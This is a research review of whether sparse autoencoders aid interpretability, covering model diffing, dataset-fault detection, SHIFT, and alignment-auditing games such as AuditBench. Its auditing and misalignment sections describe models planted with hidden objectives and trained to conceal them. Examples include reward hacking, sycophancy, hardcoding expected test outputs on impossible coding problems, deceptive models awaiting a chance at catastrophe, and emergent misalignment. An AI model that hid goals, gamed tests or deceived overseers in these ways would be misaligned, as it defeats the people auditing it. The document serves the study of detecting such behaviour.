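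The alternative methods had a language model read pairs of answers and list the differences, then summarised or clustered the lists. On average, the SAE's hypotheses described larger differences, and the language-model methods cost two to eight times as much. The SAE saves the most money when many models are compared, because its latents are computed only once per answer.

The toolkit also looks for concepts that occur together unexpectedly. For two latents $i$ and $j$ that are active on shares $p_i$ and $p_j$ of the texts, and together on a share $p_{ij}$, it computes the normalised pointwise mutual information

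$$\frac{\ln\big(p_{ij}/(p_i\,p_j)\big)}{-\ln p_{ij}}$$

which is 0 for unrelated latents and 1 for latents that are always active together. If Croatian text and emojis each appear in 1 percent of documents, and appear together in 0.5 percent, the score is $\ln 50 / \ln 200 \approx 0.74$. Jiang and colleagues then keep high-scoring pairs whose labels have little to do with each other, which removes obvious pairs like "dog" and "pet".

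They tested this by hiding ten artificial documents among 990 ordinary ones. Some of the ten were Croatian texts full of emojis, and others discussed baseball rules in slang. The SAE recovered these pairings. A language model that read the documents in one batch found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the documents. On real texts, the pairs that the SAE found also held up better when checked than those from a language model or a correlated topic model. But counting across a thousand documents in one reading is hard for a language model. A stronger baseline would have the language model tag each document separately and a program count the tags, though that would cost more.

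In clustering, SAEs gave researchers more control over how texts were grouped. Jiang and colleagues grouped 1,000 written solutions to maths problems. Ordinary embeddings grouped them by subject, such as money or time, even when the researchers used an embedding model that accepts instructions and asked it to group by reasoning style. When the researchers kept only the SAE latents with labels related to step-by-step reasoning, the groups reflected how people had written the solutions. However, the SAE groups weren't cleaner, since a language model that saw only the group descriptions put 68 percent of texts back in the right group for the three SAE examples the researchers show, compared with 78 percent for ordinary embeddings.

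The toolkit's retrieval results fit the distinction between known and unknown concepts less well. In retrieval, a user describes a property and the system finds texts that have it, so the concept is known in advance. SAEs generally matched or beat the other methods, especially on texts that resembled the SAE's training data. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a text about loops, while the SAE returned a text that repeated itself. Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs can also do well with known concepts. Their distinction is therefore a useful guide to where SAEs have an advantage, but it doesn't determine which method will perform better on a given task.

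### The 2026 head-to-head

Language models are the more serious test of the argument, since they can propose concepts without labels for them. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared them with SAEs in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. Nanda worked on both this study and the toolkit. Kempf and colleagues adapted Jiang's SAE method, for example by giving the reader model the user's prompt as well as the answer. They also improved the language-model method, in which a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, a program clusters these differences, and a language model turns each cluster into a hypothesis. The researchers ran both methods on answers to 1,000 real user prompts and evaluated the hypotheses on 500 others.

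They thought that earlier work had measured quality badly. Suppose that a hypothesis applies to a share $f$ of the answer pairs, and that it picks the right model in a share $a$ of those. The difference in frequency between the two models is then roughly

$$f a - f(1 - a) = f(2a - 1)$$

A hypothesis that applies to 4 percent of pairs and is always right scores 0.04, the same as one that applies to every pair and is right 52 percent of the time, even though the second barely distinguishes the models. Kempf and colleagues therefore reported frequency and accuracy separately. They also had language models rate how interesting and how abstract each hypothesis was, and measured how many hypotheses a judge accepted on the original data.

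The SAE and language-model methods scored about the same on accuracy, frequency and interest in all three experiments. The language-model method consistently gave more abstract descriptions and usually had more of its hypotheses accepted. One experiment compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The newer version used tables in 13.9 percent of answers, up from 0.7 percent. Both methods detected the change, but the language model wrote that the newer version used tables to organise information, while the SAE's hypothesis described more pipe and hyphen characters, which form tables in plain text.

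Another experiment used a Qwen model finetuned on risky financial advice, which made it give harmful advice more widely. Both methods found the harmful advice. Only the language-model method detected that the answers had become much shorter, falling from an average of 496 tokens to 68. The SAE method may tend to miss such changes because it records whether a concept appears anywhere in an answer, and length isn't a concept that appears at any one point. The SAE method did find some patterns specific to finance that the language-model method missed, such as promoting aggressive growth strategies.

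In the last experiment, researchers had finetuned a Gemma model to assume that its user was a woman. Neither method detected this, though both detected that the answers were shorter and worse, which was a real side effect of the finetuning. Few of the prompts were likely to elicit the assumption, and the model never stated it in its answers. A method that analyzes only the answers can't detect a difference that doesn't appear in them, whether or not it uses an SAE. Kempf and colleagues thought that a method with access to the model's internals might have detected the assumption.

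These results weaken the toolkit's claim to find larger differences than language models do, partly because that claim used the combined measure that Kempf and colleagues criticise. The results don't remove the toolkit's cost advantage, since all five measures concern the quality of the hypotheses. The same pattern had already appeared in Jiang's comparison, where SAE hypotheses were more specific and language models described broader qualities. Kempf and colleagues suggest using SAEs for details such as formatting and particular words, and language models for changes in behaviour, and they also suggest combining the two. Neither their evaluation nor Jiang's shows how many real differences both methods missed.

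HypotheSAEs has a stronger record, with nearly twice as many successful hypotheses as the next-best published method. But the language-model methods it was compared with used models from 2024, and language models are likely to get better at proposing hypotheses. The most important test would repeat that comparison with a current language model proposing the hypotheses and the same held-out check applied to every method.

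### One clustering method among several

In the discussion under DeepMind's post, one participant described SAEs as an unsupervised technique, like clustering, for partly making sense of activations, and doubted that they find a model's "true representational directions". The participant thought SAEs could help generate hypotheses, but wasn't sure they did so better than methods that don't need access to a model's internals or methods that don't need compute-heavy training beforehand. Marks agreed with most of this.

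An SAE works much like ordinary clustering, except that it can put each text in several groups at once instead of one, with a strength for each. A TopK SAE limited to one active latent per text would be very close to clustering. Overlapping groups suit headlines because one headline can express surprise, feature a woman and mention a video, and each of these may affect clicks. This gives SAEs a practical advantage over BERTopic, whether or not their latents match anything inside a language model.

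The later work answers the participant's two practical worries. HypotheSAEs took 18 minutes on one graphics processor to train its SAE and produce its hypotheses for the speeches, and Jiang's toolkit analyses models that outsiders can't open. But both get around these problems by applying the SAE to text. HypotheSAEs decomposes the output of an embedding model, and the toolkit decomposes the activations of a reader model, even when the question is about Grok-4. Their success is evidence that SAEs describe collections of text well, but it is weak evidence that SAEs reveal how a particular model works, which was the method's original purpose. The study of rhyme planning does examine the internal workings of the model it explains.

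The strength of the discovery argument depends on how much of interpretability's value comes from discovery. In his exchange with Marks, Nanda said that most of the appealing applications of SAEs were in hypothesis generation and discovery. He leaned towards making this the field's central focus but wasn't certain. Marks estimated that only about 35 percent of interpretability's expected value came from discovering problems nobody had anticipated. He expected more value from overseeing a model's reasoning where no data could isolate the part one cares about. Peng and colleagues acknowledge a similar objection, that the most important problems may involve concepts people can already name, and reply that many fields have important questions involving concepts people can't yet name.

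The participant who compared SAEs to clustering still thought interpretability was worth pursuing. Today, methods without access to a model's internals can often explain why a model did something, but they may not keep working. The participant wanted researchers to try these methods first on every new problem.

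## Do sparse autoencoders find bad data better than simpler methods?

Discovery also includes checking a dataset for faults before training a classifier on it. The dataset may contain wrong labels or spurious correlations, which are cues that happen to occur with a label but have nothing to do with it. A classifier can learn either fault and still score well on test data from the same source. Smith and colleagues found SAEs helpful for finding these faults and recommended them for this use, even as they cut back their SAE research. But simpler methods can expose many of the same faults, so the dispute is about how much an SAE adds.

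### Reading the latents that differ

The procedure starts like sparse probing, by finding the latents whose average activation differs most between the positive and negative examples. The researcher then reads the latents' descriptions and the texts that activate them, instead of fitting a classifier, and judges whether each latent is related to the label. For example, a latent for violence should separate harmful requests from harmless ones, but a latent for closing brackets should not.

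Smith's team took its harmful prompts from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and its harmless ones from Alpaca, a public set of instructions for chat models. One of the latents that best separated the two sets seemed to respond to question marks. The team then found that only Alpaca contained questions, while every harmful prompt was an instruction. A classifier could have scored well by treating questions as harmless, but it would then have let through a harmful request phrased as a question. The two sets also differed in other ways, such as whether prompts ended in a bracket.

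The team wasn't sure it would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone, unless someone had read through the prompts. It also pointed out that the SAE doesn't have to be trained on the model that the classifier will run on. Because the fault is in the data, an SAE for a small open model can check data meant for a larger one.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT-3.5. A single latent distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82, although it was active mostly on full stops and other punctuation. They then checked the last token of every text and found that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Their probes used the activation on the last token, so they were exposed to this accidental difference.

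The latent's automatic description was "statistical or numerical data and measurements". Someone who read only that would have looked for numbers. Another latent sorted news articles by topic with an AUROC of about 0.99 on each of three topics, but its description was about mathematical and programming notation. The group concluded that the latent was separating the texts by length. Both descriptions could raise suspicion, because they had no sensible connection with the label, but someone also had to look at the data to identify the cue.

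These cues are also very simple. Counting which tokens are more common in one class than the other would probably have found the question marks, brackets and final full stops without a language model. An SAE should have more of an advantage with a cue that no single token carries, such as a difference in tone.

### Wrong labels in CoLA

Label errors are harder to find by counting. CoLA is a widely used dataset of English sentences, mostly from the linguistics literature, labeled by whether each is grammatical. In an SAE with about a million latents, Kantamneni's group found one that seemed to be active on ungrammatical text. Its AUROC on the CoLA labels was only 0.76, but when the group read sentences that activated the latent and were labeled grammatical, many looked mislabeled. Examples include "He will can go" and "An example of these substances be tobacco".

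To check, they had three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B) judge 1,000 random CoLA sentences, and took the majority vote as the clean label. The clean labels differed from the original ones for about 25 percent of the sentences. CoLA's creators had found 13 percent disagreement in a similar check with native English speakers.

The 25 percent is therefore probably too high as an estimate of how many labels are wrong. If the speakers and the panel had judged the same sentences, they would have had to disagree on at least 12 percent of them. One sentence near the top of the latent's list is "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did". The construction is literary but grammatical, so the CoLA label is right, but the panel judged the sentence ungrammatical. Both the latent and the panel seem to flag some sentences that are unusual but grammatical,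 so the panel's judgments probably overstate how well the latent finds wrong labels.

The group then trained three classifiers on the original labels: logistic regression on the raw activations, an SAE probe with 128 latents, and a classifier using only the grammar latent. Scored against the panel's labels on held-out sentences, all three were about as accurate as the original CoLA labels. On the sentences where the panel disputed the original label, the grammar latent did best, followed by the 128-latent probe, with logistic regression well behind.

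That looks like a win for SAEs, but the tie over all sentences means that the latent has to do worse somewhere else. Let $m$ be the share of disputed sentences, $a_d$ a classifier's accuracy on them, and $a_r$ its accuracy on the rest. Its overall accuracy is

$$m\,a_d + (1-m)\,a_r$$

With $m = 0.25$, the undisputed sentences are three times as numerous as the disputed ones, so a classifier that gains three points on the disputed sentences and still ties overall must lose one point on the rest. The original labels agree with the panel on 75 percent of sentences by definition, so the three classifiers must also agree with it on about 75 percent. The table shows how that could look for 100 sentences, with invented numbers in the last two rows.

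| | Right on 25 disputed sentences | Right on the other 75 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| Logistic regression | 8 | 67 | 75 |
| Grammar latent | 15 | 60 | 75 |

A classifier is right on a disputed sentence whenever it disagrees with the original label, so random guessing would get half of them right. Logistic regression does badly on these sentences partly because its thousands of weights let it learn to reproduce the wrong labels, while a classifier with one latent can't fit the labels closely enough to do so.

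The tie also determines how useful the latent is for finding errors. Suppose an editor rechecks every sentence where a classifier disagrees with the original label. In the table, the latent disagrees with 30 labels, and the panel sides with the latent on 15 of them. Logistic regression disagrees with 16, and the panel sides with it on 8. The proportion is one half for any classifier that ties with the original labels, because a tie means that each is right equally often where they disagree. An editor checking sentences at random would find an error only a quarter of the time, so both classifiers' lists of disagreements are useful. The latent's list is longer and no less accurate, which is an advantage if the editor wants to find as many errors as possible.

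### The same faults without an SAE

Kantamneni's group first found these faults with latents, then tried to find them without latents. For CoLA, they listed the sentences labeled "grammatical" that logistic regression most confidently classified as ungrammatical. The top five included "In front of them happen" and "Susan hopes herself to sleep", as well as the tobacco sentence from the latent's list. An editor would also see from this list that something was wrong with the labels, and none of its sentences is as clearly well formed as the Gilgamesh sentence.

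For the AI texts, Kantamneni and colleagues ran the trained regression over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that nearly all of the ten tokens with the highest output were punctuation. They concluded that simple baselines gave similar results to SAEs for both spurious correlations and data quality. Smith and colleagues thought the same method would probably have worked on their own data.

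The group still saw two advantages for SAEs, one of them practical. Public websites such as Neuronpedia already store descriptions and example texts for the latents of many SAEs, so a researcher can look up a suspicious latent in seconds. To interpret a probe, they must first run it over millions of tokens.

The other advantage of an SAE is that its latents separate the cues, while a probe combines everything it has learned into one score. Suppose a probe's output rises by 3 on a question mark and by 1 on a closing bracket. A list of the tokens with the highest output will be full of question marks, and the researcher may never reach the brackets. An SAE with a latent for each would show both. DeepMind's prompts differed in several ways at once, so this situation does occur. But a researcher without an SAE could remove the question marks, retrain the probe and read the new list, repeating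 this for each cue. Neither group measured the SAE's advantage, which would require planting several cues of known strength in a dataset and counting how many each method finds in a given time.

Marks agreed that the result makes the SAE's achievement less impressive. But he thought it mostly moves credit from SAEs to other interpretability methods, since reading what a probe responds to is arguably interpretability as well. That is a fair defence of interpretability, but the only advantages it leaves SAEs are their convenience and their separate list of cues.

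### Removing a cue with SHIFT

The usual way to stop a classifier from using a known spurious cue is to collect examples in which the cue doesn't match the label. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) proposed SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), which needs no such examples.

They tested it on professional biographies, where the task is to tell nurses from professors. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so a classifier could get every answer right by detecting gender. The classifier was a linear probe on layer 4 of Pythia-70M that averaged over all the tokens of a biography. They had also trained SAEs on the outputs of each layer's components, with 32,768 latents each. SHIFT then has four steps:

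1. Estimate how much each latent affects the classifier's output.
2. Have a person look at the most influential latents and decide which have nothing to do with the profession.
3. Set those latents to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. Optionally, train the probe again on the same biased data with those latents still switched off.

Switching off thousands of latents one at a time would take too long, so the first step uses an approximation. If $m$ is the classifier's output and $f_i$ the activation of latent $i$, the effect of removing the latent is roughly

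$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\,(0 - f_i)$$

If a latent has an activation of 2 and each extra unit raises the output by 0.5, removing the latent should lower the output by about 1. One backward pass through the model computes all these slopes. The estimate goes wrong when the slope changes between 2 and 0, so the group averaged the slope over ten points in that range.

They scored the results on a balanced set of biographies, with as many male as female nurses and professors. The last column of the table gives the accuracy on the worst-scoring of the four groups (male nurses, female nurses, male professors, female professors). The gender column shows how well the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so a value near 50 means the classifier no longer detects gender.

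| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on biased data | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Classifier limited to concepts chosen in advance | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Latents switched off by a rule that uses balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Neurons switched off by the same rule | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
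| Probe trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as a probe trained on balanced data, even though it used only biased data. A person reading latents also chose them at least as well as a rule that had information about which ones carried the gender signal. This is the strongest result for Marks's proposal that people should choose a probe's latents by their meaning. The same rule did much worse when it switched off neurons instead of latents, so the latents themselves helped.

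*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports a further improvement from replacing the general SAE with one trained to capture rare concepts. But the latents were chosen with the rule that uses balanced data, so the result measures the quality of the latents and doesn't test the case where balanced data is missing.

### Deleting the words instead

In 2025, Tim Hua tested a much simpler method in *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*. He deleted the pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and trained a linear probe on the remaining text. On layer 1 of the same model, the probe reached 93.7 percent accuracy on balanced biographies and 89.2 percent on the worst group, slightly better than SHIFT with retraining. A probe trained on a different model's token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer, still reached 92.7 percent,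 so the task hardly needed a language model.

The comparison isn't perfectly even. On layer 4, where Marks and Rager's group had put its probe, deleting words scored 86.5 percent, below SHIFT both with and without retraining. Choosing the layer by its score on balanced biographies uses data that the task is supposed to withhold. Still, a method that takes a few lines of code came close enough to show that the test was too easy.

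Hua also found out why SHIFT worked. Marks and Rager's group had switched off 55 latents, 10 of them in the SAE right after the embedding. The model hasn't combined any words at that point, so a latent there can respond only to the current token, and switching off a latent for "she" is almost the same as deleting the word. Switching off only those 10 latents gave 85.6 percent accuracy overall and 72.3 percent in the worst group. Switching off only the other 45 gave 84 percent overall and 58.5 percent in the worst group.

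Marks accepted the criticism. Under Hua's post, he distinguished between showing that a method works as intended and showing that it beats the alternatives. SHIFT had worked as intended, because switching off latents could have left enough gender information for the classifier to relearn the cue, and it didn't. But the results from deleting words showed that SHIFT didn't beat the alternatives. Marks was also wary of arguing that SHIFT has no reason to fail on harder cues where deleting words will. If SHIFT worked here only because it amounted to deleting words, it might fail on those cues too. He saw only "very weak evidence" that it would work more generally.

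Switching off the 45 later latents raised accuracy from about 62 to 84 percent without changing the embedding, so SHIFT did remove some gender information that the model had already processed. But the gap in the worst group shows that it removed this information less completely.

Marks mentioned another advantage of SHIFT, that a person reading latents may spot a cue nobody had noticed, while someone deleting words has to know which words to delete. But the earlier comparison with linear probes weakens this argument too, and in the discussion of DeepMind's results he said he wasn't sure that interpretability was useful for discovering a spurious correlation. He was impressed by being able to remove a known spurious correlation without labelled data for it.

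### When no data isolates the cue

Beyond the example of nurses and professors, Marks thinks that most of the value of interpretability lies in situations where people can't get data that separates what they want a model to do from what they don't. He gave his reasons most fully in *principles for picking practical interpretability projects*. He describes ordinary machine learning as a way to turn data and a method of judging a model's behaviour into a model that behaves well. He thinks it does this so effectively that interpretability is unlikely to beat it on problems people can see in the model's behaviour, which he says include most steering and most classification. In his view, interpretability has a chance only where something prevents people from collecting the data or judging the behaviour.

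His everyday example is a classifier that looks for pneumonia in chest x-rays. If all the x-rays with pneumonia come from one hospital and all those without it come from another, the classifier will learn to tell the hospitals apart. Fixing the data might mean moving sick patients from one hospital to the other.

He also gives two examples of AI systems deceiving people. A model may behave well only until it is sure it can get away with something catastrophic, and any fake opportunity that researchers build may contain signs that it is fake. Another model may report what it thinks people believe instead of what it believes. People can write questions on which those two answers would differ, but if they don't know the right answer, they can't tell which one the model gave.

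The main objection is that researchers could put the same effort into making the missing data. Marks partly accepts this. He wrote that getting better data is often simpler and that people should probably try it first when they aren't doing research.

The objection holds for the biographies. The researchers had biographies of male nurses but left them out of the training data to create the problem. Someone who knows that gender is the cue could also create the missing data by swapping the pronouns in half the biographies, or by asking a language model to rewrite them. Deleting or swapping words needs no gender labels, although Marks thought that classifiers limited to chosen concepts were the only other technique that could work without them.

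The objection is weaker for the x-rays, because signs of the hospital can't simply be deleted from an image as pronouns can from a biography. It still has some force, because researchers might be able to persuade the hospitals to exchange some scans of new patients, and even a few dozen would show whether a repaired classifier was still detecting the hospital. The alternative is to train an SAE on an image model and have someone recognise which latents respond to the hospital, though those latents may track something as hard to name as the contrast of a particular machine. Which approach takes less work depends on the case, and SHIFT's results on biographies are little evidence either way.

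The objection is weakest for deceptive models. More questions of the same kind won't help if the people marking the answers share the mistaken beliefs that the model is imitating. Researchers could use questions where they know the answer and pretend not to, but a capable model might behave differently if it recognises the pretence. So Marks's argument is most convincing, and matters most, in the cases least like those SHIFT has been tested on.

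Missing data also makes a repair hard to check. Marks and Rager's group knew that SHIFT had worked because they tested it on balanced biographies. In a real case, nobody would have that test set, so the user would have to trust that a person had found all the latents that carry the cue. Descriptions of latents are often wrong, and the group's SAEs left 1 to 15 percent of the variance in the activations unexplained, so switching off latents could miss part of the cue.

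SHIFT does get help from outside the biased data, because its SAEs were trained on general text. Gender and profession vary separately in that text, which is probably why the SAEs have separate latents for them. An SAE can therefore add knowledge from unlabelled text when the labelled data can't separate two concepts. This is an advantage over a linear probe, which is trained only on the labelled examples. But a language model that rewrites biographies has also learned from general text, so an SAE isn't the only way to use that knowledge.

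Marks reported one encouraging result in a harder setting, emergent misalignment, where models trained to write insecure code often become harmful in unrelated ways. His collaborators used an interpretability method to control what a model learned, without changing the training data. The model still wrote insecure code but was up to ten times less misaligned than usual. A list of words could not have removed the misalignment. But people can observe it by talking to the model, so by Marks's own rule, ordinary training with extra data should be a strong alternative.

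Hua suggested tests closer to the cases that Marks cares about. Researchers could use SHIFT to improve the linear probes that Apollo Research built to detect deception, or to find and switch off the latents that make a reward model (a model that scores answers during training) favour flattery. Deception and flattery depend on what a whole passage means. If SHIFT beat both linear probes and word deletion on these tests, that would be much better evidence for SAEs than the results on the biographies.

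## Do successful audits show that sparse autoencoders help?

In an alignment audit, investigators try to find hidden or unintended behaviour in a model. In principle this suits SAEs better than the probing tests did, because the auditor doesn't know in advance what to look for. Both sides of the 2025 exchange liked the idea. Nanda told Marks that he was particularly excited about tasks that involve debugging or understanding a model, partly because of an audit Marks had helped run.

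An audit of an ordinary model is hard to score because nobody knows what it should find. Researchers get around this with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a particular unwanted behavior and investigators who don't know what it is try to identify it. The group usually also trains the model not to reveal the behavior when asked, since otherwise the game would be too easy. A tool's uplift is the difference between how often investigators succeed with it and without it. A tool can have no uplift even if everything it reports is true, because the investigators might have reached the same answer just by talking to the model.

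### The game of March 2025

The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, March 2025). Four teams of people investigated a model whose hidden objective was reward hacking, which means exploiting errors in how training scores a model's answers. Three of the teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. The teams' methods included talking to the model, analysing its training data and reading SAE latents.

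That looked like good evidence for SAEs, and Marks later listed the game among the tasks where SAE-based techniques had at first seemed the best available. But his group had also found that semantic search was a good baseline. Semantic search lets an investigator type a description of a suspicion and read the training texts closest to it in meaning, without access to the model's internals.

Marks drew a broader lesson from this than from the results on spurious correlations. He thought it was almost entirely a lesson about interpretability as a whole, because understanding training data without interpretability had turned out to be easier than expected. Semantic search needs the training data, which outside auditors rarely have. But they usually can't see a closed model's activations either, so SAEs have a clear advantage mainly on open models whose developers keep the training data private.

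Games with human teams are also a slow way to compare tools. Four teams is a small sample, and a team that knows the answer can't play again. Researchers therefore began to use language models as investigators. The 2025 post *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that solved the March 2025 game 13 percent of the time under realistic conditions, and 42 percent when a second agent combined the findings of many parallel runs. The agent had chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools, so these rates alone don't show how much the SAEs contributed.

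### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues, including Marks, built AuditBench to compare tools one at a time. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open chat model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters every user, another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. For each behaviour, they trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described the model behaving that way. They made an easier and a harder version for each combination of behaviour and training method, depending on how well the model had learned to conceal its behaviour, which makes $14 \times 2 \times 2 = 56$ models.

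The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model from Anthropic. In all 13 set-ups it could chat with the target model, and in most it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to name ten possible hidden behaviours, and a run succeeded if a language model judged any of them right. The researchers ran it 16 times on every target with every set-up, for 896 runs per set-up. With that many runs, chance alone can produce a gap of about four points between two equally good tools.

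The SAE tool used an SAE that Goodfire trained on the original Llama model. The researchers ran each target model on 50 general questions of the kind an investigator might ask, and recorded the 50 most active latents on every token at layer 50. If each prompt had 30 tokens, that would give 75,000 entries, too many to read. So Haiku first removed latents about grammar and other low-level matters, then rated how well the remaining latents on each token fitted a common theme. The tool dropped tokens rated below 0.4 and gave the agent descriptions of the rest.

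Other tools did not use the target model's internals. In text completion, the target model continued raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it wrote the user's next message instead of its own, and in prefilling, the agent wrote the first words of the model's answer. Each of these three tools also had a "scaffolded" version, in which a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and the agent received all the results.

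| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, unaided | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| SAE latents | "little benefit" on any type of model |

The best tool that uses only prompts raised the success rate by 22.5 points, while SAEs helped the agent little on either the easy or the hard models. Steering towards honesty made the agent do worse, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

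Part of the prompting tools' lead comes from how the researchers planted the behaviours. A model that learned its behaviour from documents is likely to write similar documents when it continues raw text, and scaffolded text completion succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on those models. On models trained on conversations, the gains were modest. On the harder of those, nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than plain chat, and the best beat it by only 2.1 points. So AuditBench shows that SAEs did much worse than prompting where prompting works well, but not that prompting works well on every kind of hidden behaviour.

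### One success, and a better white-box tool

SAEs did help with one behaviour, scepticism of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. On the easier model that had learned this from documents, the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The tool listed latents for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias became clear. Auditors want this kind of help from an SAE, because none of the 50 general questions was designed to bring up regulation.

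The example is less impressive in context. This model was one of twelve that the researchers had set aside for developing their tools, and they had chosen the SAE tool's cut-off of 0.4 partly by how well it worked on this model. Scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each found the behaviour in 15 runs. Seven extra successes also raise the average over all $14 \times 16 = 224$ runs on the easier models trained on documents by only about 3 percentage points.

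An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations, also did better, with 14 successes out of 16. An oracle writes a new description each time, whereas an SAE gives the auditor a list of latents with fixed descriptions. The AuditBench version read activations from the same 50 questions at layer 40 and answered a standard query five times for each token. On the easier models trained on documents, it beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. So did one form of steering, which used a direction computed from examples where the model's first words invite a confession. Sheshadri and colleagues call the oracles the best of the tools that use a model's internals, although the oracles' answers were sometimes too general or noisy to be useful.

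The five tools that read or change internals averaged 46.9 percent on this type of model, against 40.2 percent for plain chat. That average includes the honesty steering, which hurt, and the SAE, which hardly helped, so the gain came mainly from the oracles and the other steering method. On the harder models, the five tools averaged 3 to 4 points worse than plain chat.

A defender of SAEs can object that the test used them in only one way. The agent could not choose which prompts to run through the SAE, and the tool ranked latents by how active they were rather than by how much more active they were than in the original Llama model. The SAE had also not been trained on the new behaviours. These are real restrictions, and Sheshadri and colleagues accept that more work on the tools would probably improve the results. But the oracle was limited to the same fixed prompts and still did better,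 so the choice of prompts can't be the whole explanation.

### Evidence that the agent doesn't use

Running the full agent every time is expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues hoped to develop their tools using two quicker tests. In one, Haiku received a tool's output all at once, without any conversation, and had to name ten possible behaviours. In the other, a stronger model that knew the true behaviour judged whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to help the agent, a problem the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

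One reason is that the agent doesn't use its tools enough. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, it never tried it. Scaffolding probably helps because the agent no longer has to decide whether to use a tool. A tool can also distract the agent from questions it would otherwise have asked. The researchers gave some agents summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated tester that looks for dangerous behaviour in long exchanges. These agents questioned the target about a third as often as agents without the summaries and did slightly worse overall, at 30.9 percent.

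The third reason bears most directly on SAEs. In one planted behaviour, the model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers and presenting it as a real solution. For the model with this behaviour, the SAE tool listed a latent for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is plainly related. The agents still failed to find the behaviour. They asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and never checked whether the model would cheat when a problem couldn't be solved.

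Someone who already knows the model's true behaviour will see that latent as strong evidence. An agent that doesn't know it has to choose among many explanations, since a model with an active programming latent might boast about its code or might just have trained on a lot of code. The quick test that tells its judge the true behaviour can therefore make a tool look better than it is. Agents also misread evidence that didn't come from SAEs. Petri's summaries openly described a model that grew more and more peppy during a conversation, and the agents took this for ordinary sycophancy.

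So SAEs may carry more information than the success rates suggest, and a more capable investigator might make better use of it. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. But a better investigator would probably also get more out of plain conversation, so better agents would strengthen the case for SAEs only if the uplift from SAEs grew.

### Persona latents

Developers have also used SAEs to explain behaviour that they did not plant. The best-known case is OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment, the broad harmfulness that can follow from training on insecure code. *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025) compared how active SAE latents were before and after such training. Several latents that became more active seemed to represent the persona of a bad character, and the most important was a latent for a toxic persona. Steering a normal model towards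 this latent made the model misaligned, and steering a misaligned model away from it improved the model's behaviour. The latent's activity also helped predict whether a model would be misaligned.

The steering results are good evidence that this latent is involved in the behaviour, but they can't show that anyone needed an SAE to find the direction. The researchers had versions of the model from before and after the harmful training, and anyone with both versions can steer with the difference between their average activations, without an SAE.

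There is some evidence that such subtraction works well. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Minder and colleagues, in which a language model compared activations from before and after narrow training and identified the subject of the training much more accurately than methods that used only prompts. Researchers can also compute persona vectors by writing pairs of prompts that differ in one character trait and averaging the difference in activations. Sheshadri and colleagues tried four, including "pirate" and "cartoonishly evil", but left them out of AuditBench because they did worse than the other steering methods.

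An SAE adds something to the raw difference by breaking the change into latents that already have descriptions. That may be why the OpenAI researchers could think about the change in terms of personas. Testing whether the latents help would require giving them to one group of investigators, giving another group only the raw difference, and comparing how accurately each group explains the misalignment.

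### Comparing a model with a panel of others

Latents are easier to interpret when there is something to compare them with. In July 2026, Wu and Che took this further in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*. Their atlas is an SAE with 65,536 latents that they trained on four models at once, so that each latent has one activation but a separate direction in each model. A new model then needs no SAE of its own. An auditor runs the same text through the new model and the four old ones, and fits a matrix $D$ that predicts the new model's activation $h(x)$ from the atlas latents $z(x)$. The part that the atlas can't predict is

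$$r(x) = h(x) - D\,z(x)$$

and the auditor trains a second, separate SAE on $r(x)$. The latents of the second SAE should represent whatever sets the new model apart from the other four.

To test this, Wu and Che used small finetunes to plant three objectives in versions of Mistral and Qwen. The objectives were to promote an invented brand of dessert, to argue for Ptolemy's theory of the planets, and to advocate the worship of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. With three random seeds per model, the second SAE ranked a latent for the planted objective first in all six runs. Intervening on what it found also stopped the behaviour completely for every objective in both models. For comparison, they trained an ordinary SAE and a crosscoder (a single dictionary for two models) on Mistral, and neither ranked the planted objective first.

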